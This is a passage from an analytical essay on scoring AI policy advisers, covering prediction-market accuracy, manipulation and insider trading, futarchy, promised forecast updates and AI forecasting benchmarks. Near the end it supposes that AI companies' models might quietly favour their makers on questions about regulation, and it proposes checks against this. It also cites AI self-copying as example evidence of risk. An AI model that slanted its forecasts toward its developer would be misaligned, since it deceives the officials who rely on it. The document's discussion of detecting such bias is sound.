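The value *s* measures stubbornness. The typical trader had an *s* of 0.3 and would move 70% of the way to a steady signal in one round and 91% in two. A trader with an *s* of 0.9 would need 22 rounds to move 90% of the way. Smart and colleagues found that the rich trader could shift the price, but only temporarily. The shift was proportional to the trader's share of the market's money multiplied by the trader's error. Someone with 20% of the money who overestimated a candidate by 10 points would therefore distort the price as much as someone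 with 10% of the money who was off by 20 points. The distortion was larger and lasted longer if the other traders learned slowly or copied the market price.

The most favourable assumption behind the simulation's results is that everyone gets new evidence about the truth in every round. Polls provide roughly that for elections. People betting on whether AI will cause a disaster by 2035 would get very little, so even open-minded traders would behave like the stubborn ones in the model.

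Smart and colleagues also note that much of the evidence for accurate markets comes from exchanges that limited each trader to a few thousand dollars. Kalshi said in 2024 that it could accept single trades of up to $100 million. Before that year's American election, a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket and temporarily raised Trump's odds. Many people suspected manipulation, but the trader said he had commissioned his own polls, and his bet paid off. In 2012, a trader on the exchange Intrade lost nearly $4 million backing Mitt Romney in the last two weeks of the campaign, while Romney's price stayed higher there than elsewhere. In both cases, people watching the price at the time could not tell whether the buyer had better information or just more money.

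### A million forecasts

The largest test of market accuracy so far appeared in the journal *PNAS* in October 2026. A team led by Michael Gilead, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, collected 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecasts covered ten years and 12 subjects, from elections to security, over periods ranging from hours to years. Overall, events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time (discussed in Tabarrok 2026, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*).

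According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the forecasts were well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when much of the information was still missing. They became more accurate as the event approached, mostly because people got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The early calibration is encouraging for officials, who usually need a probability well before the deadline.

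But the forecasts were biased on some of the subjects that matter most to governments. They overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events in elections. AI policy involves both technology and international relations, but officials would need the record of AI questions alone to know how to adjust prices for bias. Lowering every price by a few points could easily be a mistake, because the experts and superforecasters who answered questions about AI in recent years mostly expected too little progress. A price that is too high for the average technology question may be too low for one about AI.

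Decker calls calibration "kind of a dumb standard", since a market can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative, like the adviser who answers 35% to every question. He therefore compared the markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts. The markets did better on nearly every subject, and the only forecasts they didn't consistently beat came from sports betting, which is another kind of market. On geopolitics, they beat ViEWS, Uppsala University's model for predicting deaths in combat. He didn't find that markets with more money in them were generally more accurate, but people bet more on questions that interest them, and those questions may be harder or easier than average.

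The political scientists Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang were less impressed by the roughly 2,500 markets they studied from the 2024 American election campaign. Polymarket was the least accurate, followed by Kalshi, and the researchers suspected that traders were copying one another, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*. PredictIt, which limits how much each person can stake, was more accurate than either. That fits the worry about rich traders, although the exchanges also had different questions and traders.

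A market can also be well calibrated on average despite a fair amount of manipulation. Suppose 50,000 contracts are correctly priced at 30%, and someone pushes the price of another 1,000 up to 30% when their true chance is 10%. About 29.6% of all these events would then happen instead of 30%, a difference too small to notice on a calibration chart. But a minister who relied on one of the 1,000 manipulated prices would be using a probability three times the true one.

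A market with many traders may still contain few independent opinions. *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that the study attributes the market's accuracy to about 3% of traders, while the majority in effect pay for it. This supports Hanson and Oprea's idea that well-informed traders profit from badly informed ones. It also means that a price can depend heavily on a small group of people, some of whom may be insiders.

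### The soldier, the aide and the engineer

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Prosecutors later charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, with using classified information to bet on Polymarket that Maduro would be removed. They say he made more than $400,000. He pleaded not guilty in April, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

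Gabriel Perez, a White House aide who has since lost his job, admitted making more than $100,000 by betting on what President Trump would say in public, including in the 2026 State of the Union address. *预测市场成华盛顿“新赌场”？* (孙, 2026) reports that Perez bet on more than a dozen speeches in three months and sometimes pulled out of a bet when Trump skipped a planned passage. Kalshi noticed the bets and reported them to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the US.

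Other suspicious trading has no known culprit. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) describes a spike in bets on war an hour before American strikes began. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets placed on María Corina Machado hours before she won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize. The timing doesn't prove that the buyers in either case had inside knowledge. Some of them could have been following other buyers, or public signs that others missed.

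Technology companies have had similar cases. In May 2026 prosecutors charged a Google engineer with making more than $1 million on Polymarket from inside information about what people were searching for. A case at OpenAI is closer to AI policy. Wired reported in February 2026 that the company had fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not publicly name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the trades concerned a new model or something less important.

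These cases are a poor guide to how common insider trading is, because they include only people who got caught or left an obvious trace. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and exceeded that number in the first three months of 2026. It has suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races. It checks its customers against public records, including lists of paid campaign staff, and says it has prevented hundreds of cases. Such checks are harder on Polymarket, where people can trade under pseudonyms through digital wallets, as *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) explains. An adviser who used a friend's account could probably avoid detection on either exchange.

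### Bans and bills

In 2010, Congress banned federal employees from trading on confidential government information in the markets that the CFTC oversees. Lawyers call this the Eddie Murphy rule, after the star of *Trading Places*, a film about traders who try to profit from a stolen crop report. To enforce it, prosecutors have to prove that the employee had the information and used it. Banning certain people from betting at all is easier to enforce, because prosecutors only have to prove that they placed a bet.

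After the charges against Van Dyke, the War Department barred its soldiers and civilian staff from prediction markets. On 30 November 2026, two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Jason Crow and Mike Levin, proposed a wider ban in a bill called PROTECT. The bill would bar presidents, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices from using prediction markets at all. It would bar other executive officials and nominees from betting on political, legislative, regulatory or geopolitical outcomes.

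The bill had not passed by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Congress has tried and failed for years to ban its members from trading shares. Kalshi says it would welcome legislation on insider trading, which would also apply to its competitors.

Even if it passes, the bill would not cover many of the people who advise governments on AI. It would bar a civil servant who worked on a licensing law from betting on that law, but apparently not a think-tank researcher who helped to draft it or a company employee who lobbied against it. The researcher and the employee would still be subject to the general rules against trading on stolen or confidential information, but an adviser's knowledge of how a minister is leaning may not clearly count as stolen or confidential.

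### What insiders add and what they damage

Insiders pose a dilemma because a market is useful only if some traders know more than the official reading the price. Suppose a market gives an AI company a 30% chance of releasing a model by March, and an employee knows the release is set for February. If the employee buys until the price reaches 90%, the official learns something important that the company hasn't announced. *A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science* (Klett, 2026) proposes openly allowing insider trading in markets on scientific experiments, so that researchers could profit from knowing their own results first. They would have to put the profits into a further bet on the broader theory they were testing.

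But a market can't reveal a secret to the government without revealing it to everyone else. Landymore (2026) argues in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* that bets have been revealing military plans. If prosecutors are right about Van Dyke, his trades gave anyone watching the price, including Maduro's guards, a hint that something was about to happen. A bet based on an AI model's confidential test results could similarly alert hackers to a weakness before the developer had fixed it.

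Insiders can also profit by misleading a market before they trade on what they know. Under Hanson's rule with *b* at $1,000 and a price of 50%, an insider who knows that the event will happen makes $683 by buying straight up to 99%. If the insider instead sells down to 30% first, other traders may take this as a sign that the event is unlikely and push the price to 10%. The insider can then buy from 10% to 99%. The first trade loses $511 and the second makes $2,293, for a total profit of $1,782. The bluff fails if nobody follows it, so it works best in a market where people expect insiders and try to copy them.

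Honest traders may leave once they suspect they are trading against people who know the answer. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance would normally sell a contract that pays $1 if it happens for 40 cents, expecting an average gain of 10 cents. If one buyer in five is an insider who knows the event will happen, the seller still gains an average of 10 cents from each of the other four but loses 60 cents to the insider, for an average loss of 4 cents per trade. As people stop offering such trades, the market gets thinner and cheaper to manipulate.

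Insider trading is most dangerous when the insider can affect the result. Suppose an adviser buys 10,000 contracts at 30 cents on a government passing an AI law. She gains $7,000 if it passes and loses $3,000 if it doesn't, so she expects to break even if the true chance is 30%. If her advice to the minister raises the chance to 50%, she expects to make $2,000. She could also profit by betting against the law and advising the minister to wait. Officials who control the timing of a safety report could bet that it will miss a deadline and then delay it, and anyone who can edit a speech could bet that it will include a certain word and then add it. The adviser's trades would also make the price more accurate, so checking the market's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

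Some people try to influence how a question is resolved rather than the event itself. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) lists manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists among the year's scandals. Both can affect how a question is resolved because its rules often name a particular measurement or news report as the evidence. Polymarket settles disputed questions through a vote by holders of a digital token. In March 2025, one large holder helped to resolve a question about whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States as "yes", although Ukraine had not yet done so. A question about loss of control of an AI system would leave even more room for such disputes.

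### Why markets on policies can mislead

Hanson has proposed a system he calls futarchy, in which voters choose a country's goals and betting markets determine which policies it adopts. For example, a government considering an AI licensing law would open two markets on whether a serious AI accident happens within five years. Trades in the first would count only if the law passed, and trades in the second only if it failed. The organisers would refund everyone in the market whose condition was not met. If the first market showed a lower chance of an accident than the second, the government would pass the law.

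Like other conditional forecasts, these two prices can make a good law look dangerous, because governments may pass it only when the danger is already high. A government's promise to follow the market doesn't entirely remove the problem, because traders also have to consider what new information prices will reflect before the decision.

For example, suppose policy A has either a 70% or a 30% chance of preventing an accident, with both equally likely, and policy B has a 60% chance. A technical review next month will show which figure is right for A, and the government will then choose the policy with the higher price. A bet on A counts only if the government chooses A, which will happen only if the review is favourable. Traders should therefore pay 70 cents for that bet today, although A's current chance of success is only 50%. A minister who acted on today's prices, before the review, would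 choose A even though B is more likely to prevent an accident on current evidence.

The blogger Dynomight made a similar argument in 2025 in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*. Hanson considers the flaw minor. The distortion shrinks if the government decides at a time fixed in advance, just after the final prices, and if its decision-makers also trade, so that prices already include what they know. But bills like PROTECT would forbid American officials to make such trades, so a government would have to choose between keeping its decision-makers out of the market and having prices include their knowledge.

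Refunds also make policy markets cheaper to manipulate. Suppose traders correctly think that policy C has an 80% chance of preventing an accident and policy D has a 70% chance. A company that prefers D sells contracts on C until their price falls to 60%. With *b* at $1,000, this would lose the company about $92 on average in an ordinary market. In a market with refunds, if the government responds by choosing D, it cancels every trade on C and the company gets its money back. A trader who pushes C's price back up to only 69% earns nothing, because the government still chooses D.

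Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues showed in 2011 that traders can have a reliable incentive to be honest in such a market only if every policy has some chance of adoption, whatever its price. The government could choose C 1% of the time even when its price was lower, and multiply everyone's gains and losses by 100 when it did. The company's expected loss would then return to $92. Random adoption would also show what a policy causes, as it does in a medical trial, if the government could repeat the choice many times, but a country passes an AI licensing law only once. The government would also have to explain why it had chosen at random a policy that the market rated worse.

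## How could AI advice be scored with fewer distortions?

If an adviser says in advance what evidence would change her forecast and by how much, a government can score how she responds to that evidence long before anyone knows whether a disaster will happen. She doesn't have to beat a rival or bet money on the outcome.

### Promising an update

Suppose an adviser puts a 5% chance on a certain AI disaster by 2035. She would be most worried by an AI system that could copy itself onto outside computers and keep running for a month while a security team tried to remove it. She thinks there is a 40% chance that an official test will find this capability within a year. She promises to raise her forecast to 8% if it does, and to lower it to 3% if the year ends without such a result.

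An official can check these numbers the day she registers them, because her forecast today has to equal the weighted average of the two later ones:

0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 3% = 3.2% + 1.8% = 5%

To see why, imagine 1,000 possible futures. The capability appears in 400 of them, and 32 of those end in disaster. It doesn't appear in the other 600, and 18 of those end in disaster. That makes 50 disasters in all, or 5%. If she had promised to go up to 8% if the capability appeared but to stay at 5% otherwise, her average forecast afterwards would be 6.2%. She would then be either understating the risk today or planning to ignore good news.

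The same futures also show how informative she thinks the test is. The capability appears in 64% of the futures that end in disaster (32 of 50) and in 39% of the others (368 of 950), so she considers it about 1.7 times as likely to appear if a disaster is coming as if one isn't. Another expert may find this ratio easier to dispute than the 5%, because it concerns one specific piece of evidence.

The check catches numbers that are inconsistent with each other, but consistent numbers can still be wrong. An adviser who says 50% now, 80% if the capability appears and 30% if it doesn't would also pass.

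### Scoring the forecast and the promise

At the end of the year, the government can give her 40% forecast a Brier score, which is 0.36 if the capability has appeared and 0.16 if it hasn't. The government can learn very little about her from a single result, so she would need to register perhaps ten such pieces of evidence a year.

To score the promise, the government asks for her disaster forecast again. If the capability has appeared and she now says 6%, she has made one third of the change she promised.

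Among the political experts Tetlock studied, hedgehogs took much more credit for successes than blame for failures. They made 80% of the change in belief that Bayes' rule required after being right, but only 19% after being wrong, while foxes made 60% and 59%, according to LeCompte's review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. The table uses these percentages as a rough guide to how a worried adviser might update if she sees the capability as proof that she was right.

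| Adviser | Forecast if the capability appears | Forecast if it doesn't | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her promise | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Typical fox | 6.8% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Typical hedgehog | 7.4% | 4.6% | 5.7% |

The fox changes her mind too little, but equally in both directions, whereas the hedgehog's forecast will tend to rise whatever the tests find. A sceptical hedgehog who also starts at 5%, but treats the capability's absence as proof that he was right, would have an average forecast of 4.3%. The two hedgehogs would tend to move further apart on the same evidence, and a record of promises would show this.

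Checking whether 8% and 3% were the right numbers is much harder, because only one of them will ever apply and nobody can score it until 2035. The government could ask for the same kind of promise about a nearer and more common event, such as an AI-powered attack that closes a hospital within two years.

### How an adviser could still evade it

An adviser can pass a check on whether she updates as promised by registering 5% now and 5% whatever the test finds. She may be honest, since the test might be uninformative. But if an official asks her about ten pieces of evidence and she says none would change her estimate, the official learns that new evidence is unlikely to change her advice.

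She could also seem open-minded by choosing dramatic evidence that almost certainly won't appear. Suppose she promises to raise her forecast from 5% to 50% if an AI system seizes a military base next year, and gives that a 1% chance. By her own estimate, she has a 99% chance of only having to lower her forecast to about 4.5%. Officials can spot this by multiplying the size of each promised change by its probability and adding up the results. Her expected change is 0.9 percentage points, against 2.4 for the adviser in the main example.

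Another adviser might raise her forecast to 8% when the capability appears, as promised, and then lower it back to 5%, citing better monitoring by AI companies. The second change could be right, because other things happen in a year. The government could ask her to record each change separately, with its date and reason, and check whether she finds offsetting news only when the evidence goes against her.

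Besides near misses and bad timing, LeCompte lists other excuses that Tetlock's experts made. They claimed that the test was logically flawed, that an unlikely shock had intervened, or that they had made the right mistake because the opposite error would have been worse. Someone who makes a conditional forecast can always say that the condition was never truly met, but an independent referee can rule on whether it was. An official could also ask the adviser beforehand which excuses she would accept from a rival.

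Honest advisers may also break their promises, because people are bad at predicting how evidence will affect them. In an experiment by Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024), people departed significantly from Bayes' rule when they thought through hypothetical evidence, partly because the evidence seemed less informative when it was hypothetical. An adviser might therefore promise too small a change and rightly make a larger one after seeing the test result. If the government deducted points for any gap between the promised and actual change, it would penalise her for updating well, so it would do better to ask her to explain the gap.

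In Tetlock's scenario exercises, experts who imagined possible outcomes in detail judged each one more likely, until the probabilities of all the alternatives added up to much more than 100%. Foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs. The consistency check would catch many such errors, but it wouldn't show which probability to change.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, propose that rival schools of thought negotiate these promises and that scorecards reward people for keeping them. A rival has a good reason to reject a promise that is trivial or impossible to test. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.5% and agrees to go to 2% if the capability appears. If it does and both sides keep their word, the ratio of the worried adviser's forecast to the sceptic's falls from ten to four.

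Participants in the 2023 project on disagreements about AI risk made promises of this kind, but most of the events they considered have until 2030 to happen, so it is too early to know how many promises they will keep. No government seems to have scored its AI policy advisers this way.

### Five other design choices

A scoring system also needs rules about who asks the questions, how rewards work and who sees the results. The evidence for these rules is uneven, and little of it comes from AI advice.

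| Design choice | Main evidence | Use in AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders set the questions | Forecasters can improve their averages by skipping hard questions | Tried in the 2022 existential risk tournament and the monthly expert panel |
| Pay depends on average score, not on winning | Proofs and simulations show that contests reward exaggeration | No known government use |
| Reviewers judge both reasoning and results | A randomised experiment on geopolitical questions | The 2022 tournament rewarded accuracy and useful written reasons |
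| Scores stay private at first | No direct test | Only on paper |
| Advisers must explain disagreement with a crowd | Interviews with officials | Only on paper |

If outsiders set the questions, an adviser can't choose easy ones, but the outsiders may choose questions that are merely easy to resolve. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says the company takes question topics from decision-makers to avoid turning forecasting into a parlour game. But a minister who has just announced a policy may prefer questions that will make it look successful. It would be safer if the minister named the decision and an independent referee wrote the questions.

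A government could simply pay for average accuracy, for example by offering each adviser £10,000 minus £20,000 times her average Brier score. Someone who always said 50% would earn £5,000, and someone with an average score of 0.15 would earn £7,000. Her rivals' scores wouldn't affect her pay, so exaggerating would cost her money on average. But if officials invite back only the top scorer, they recreate a winner-take-all contest, which can reward exaggeration.

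In the 2014–15 experiment, judging forecasters on both reasoning and results worked as a compromise between judging them on either alone. A government could at first judge AI advice mostly on its reasoning, because few questions will have resolved, and give results more weight as they arrive.

Keeping scores private at first might help because people tend to defend positions they have taken in public. The closest real example is the Canadian intelligence unit, whose analysts' numbers stayed internal, though nobody tested whether privacy contributed to their accuracy. But if scores are private at first and the worst eight of 20 advisers leave before publication, the remaining 12 will make the whole scheme look better than it was. To prevent this, the government should announce at the start when it will publish everyone's scores, including those of advisers who have left.

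If advisers must explain why they disagree with the crowd, the rule needs a threshold. It could require an explanation when an adviser's odds are more than three times the crowd's or less than a third of them. If the crowd's forecast is 5%, an adviser would have to explain any forecast above about 14% or below about 1.7%. A threshold in percentage points would work badly for rare disasters, since it would treat 0.1% and 3% as nearly the same. Some advisers would stay just inside the limit to avoid having to explain, so officials should collect their forecasts before showing them the crowd's.

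Many of the officials who discussed crowd forecasts with researchers supported such a duty, though their support is not evidence of its effects. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a model for presenting the information. The group, which monitors American democracy, published forecasts from the Metaculus crowd and three AI forecasting companies, along with the AI systems' reasons, and added its experts' forecasts for six events. Readers can quickly see where the experts disagree with both the crowd and the AI systems.

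### A proposal for a new American programme

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a US programme that would adopt some of these ideas. In a memo, it asks the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to hire a federally funded research centre to run a pilot. It suggests either RAND's forecasting initiative, whose platform has since closed, or a centre run by the non-profit MITRE.

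The memo's main change from earlier programmes is to involve the people who will use the forecasts. Staff from bodies such as the National Security Council and the Defense Department would help write the questions, and a reviewer would check that each was answerable and relevant to policy. In a crisis, the programme would write new questions quickly. Officials could request forecasts through a simple process, read them in their regular briefings, and use a dashboard to see why forecasters disagreed.

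The programme would also review how forecasts had influenced decisions and what happened afterwards. None of the earlier programmes left a public record of this, so even a small pilot could provide some of the missing evidence. The federation hopes forecasts will also bring out views that people hesitate to express in front of their superiors.

The memo is less clear about incentives. It says that any new programme must consider what agencies stand to gain, but not whether individual analysts would receive scores, who would see them or what would happen to people who did badly. It presents crowd forecasting as an addition to ordinary analysis, which may reduce resistance but also makes the forecasts easier to ignore. It opens by quoting the head of RAND on how much money better forecasts could save, and RAND is one of the two organisations it suggests for the work.

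The proposal covers national security in general, not AI. There is no public sign that the government has adopted it.

### AI systems as a benchmark

Good forecasts used to be too expensive to serve as a check on every adviser. Alexander says hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI forecasting system can do a lot of research on the same question and answer it within the hour. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes one that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question, though de Neufville works with the company that makes the system.

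Advisers' records on different questions would be easier to compare if each were measured against the score of a cheap AI system on the same questions. Suppose one adviser has an average Brier score of 0.20 where the AI scored 0.24, and another has 0.10 where the AI scored 0.08. The second adviser has the better score, since lower is better, but only the first improved on forecasts the government could have got almost for free. An adviser who copied the AI's forecasts would match its score, which would show that she had added nothing.

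The benchmark is useful only if AI systems forecast well, and by 2026 they did. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them on ForecastBench, which combines questions generated automatically from data such as share prices and conflict records with questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

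In October, the best AI systems scored 68.8 and superforecasters 68.9, while ordinary people averaged 62.8, according to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). On this scale, someone who always says 50% gets 50 and a perfect forecaster gets 100.

The institute lists several reasons for caution. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty that becomes less reliable with time. The results could also shift as more questions resolve, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but doesn't seem to have published results by early December.

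Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated. This is fair, since its forecasters normally work in teams, and teams did better in the IARPA tournament. Good Judgment's earlier article *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster's warning that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck. But luck can't easily explain why several systems from different companies caught up at about the same time.

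Good Judgment also points out that some AI systems may be copying market prices. In an earlier ForecastBench test, forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. A system that copies prices could still be a good benchmark for questions with a busy market, but it would be much less useful for most AI policy questions, which have no such market.

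Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving people and AI systems the same new questions each season. It compares the combined forecast of ten professional forecasters with that of the ten best bots (the AI systems that people enter). A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
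| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals won clearly in three of the first four seasons. In summer 2026 they led by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 1 December 2026). Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Metaculus reported that the true figure for spring could plausibly have been anywhere from −4.9 to +2.4. Chance could easily explain the small improvement from spring to summer, but not the much larger one since 2025.

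Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, though professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Wilson also found that combining all 274 bots gave a score of −12.08, far worse than combining the best ten. A government that wants a benchmark should therefore choose a few systems with good records instead of averaging every available system.

Open contests show similar results but are weaker evidence. According to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and an AI came third. In late August, with the summer contest still under way, AI systems held five of the top ten places. Each contest has only about 50 questions, so the ranking depends heavily on luck.

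A government should also be careful about accepting a developer's own tests. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 people who had built prizewinning bots and found that they often tested the bots piecemeal. Some worried that a bot tested on past events might find later articles that reveal the answer. A bot that does so can score very well in the test and do much worse on new questions.

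### What nobody has tested yet

AI systems' weakness on conditional questions matters most, because a promised update is itself a conditional forecast. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Alexander. Today's systems are probably better, but the experts he spoke to thought they were still behind top superforecasters and didn't know whether they had passed an average intelligent person. Until the institute has results from a new test it is preparing, officials have little reason to let an AI system decide whether an adviser should have moved to 8% or to 6%.

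Ministers also want to know what a policy would cause, which is even harder. An AI system could forecast all 1,024 combinations of ten relevant yes-or-no conditions, then compare those that differ only in the policy, but nobody has shown that this works. The institute is testing causal forecasts on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Success would be encouraging, but a parliament is less predictable than a game with fixed rules.

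AI systems have also underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI announced a solution in September. An adviser who had said 30% would have looked extreme against this benchmark, although her forecast was closer to the truth. Officials might have learned something by asking her to explain the disagreement, but marking her down for disagreeing would have been a mistake.

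Long-run AI forecasts remain almost untested. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved between January and May, and no language model is old enough for anyone to have checked its ten-year forecasts. Short-run scores may still give some indication of long-run accuracy, since Tetlock's 2005 book found that people who did better on short-term political questions also did better on longer-term ones. Tetlock and colleagues later studied slow-moving subjects such as national borders and found that accuracy fell faster over time on those where experts had no short-run advantage. Neither study shows that the same holds for AI systems or for risks with no precedent.

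### When AI companies' models forecast AI policy

Two of the three developers that matched the superforecasters in July, xAI and Google DeepMind, belong to companies that AI laws would regulate. Some independent forecasting firms also build on large companies' models. If a minister asked such a system whether a licensing law would prevent accidents and it gave a low probability, the company might have influenced the answer through training, deliberately or not, and the minister could not easily tell. Harford is also uneasy about relying on forecasts from systems that the world's most powerful companies control, partly because people often use predictions to shape the future as well as describe it.

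Accuracy tests can't rule out this kind of bias. A model could forecast elections and share prices without bias and still slightly favour its maker on the few questions that affect the maker's profits. A government could check for this by asking models from several companies how likely each company is to have a serious accident. If every model gave its own maker the lowest probability, that would be a warning sign.

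That test would miss a bias the companies share, such as a bias against regulation in general. The government could add human forecasters with no stake in the industry and run downloadable models on its own computers so no company could change the answers later. It would still rely on what the models learned in training.
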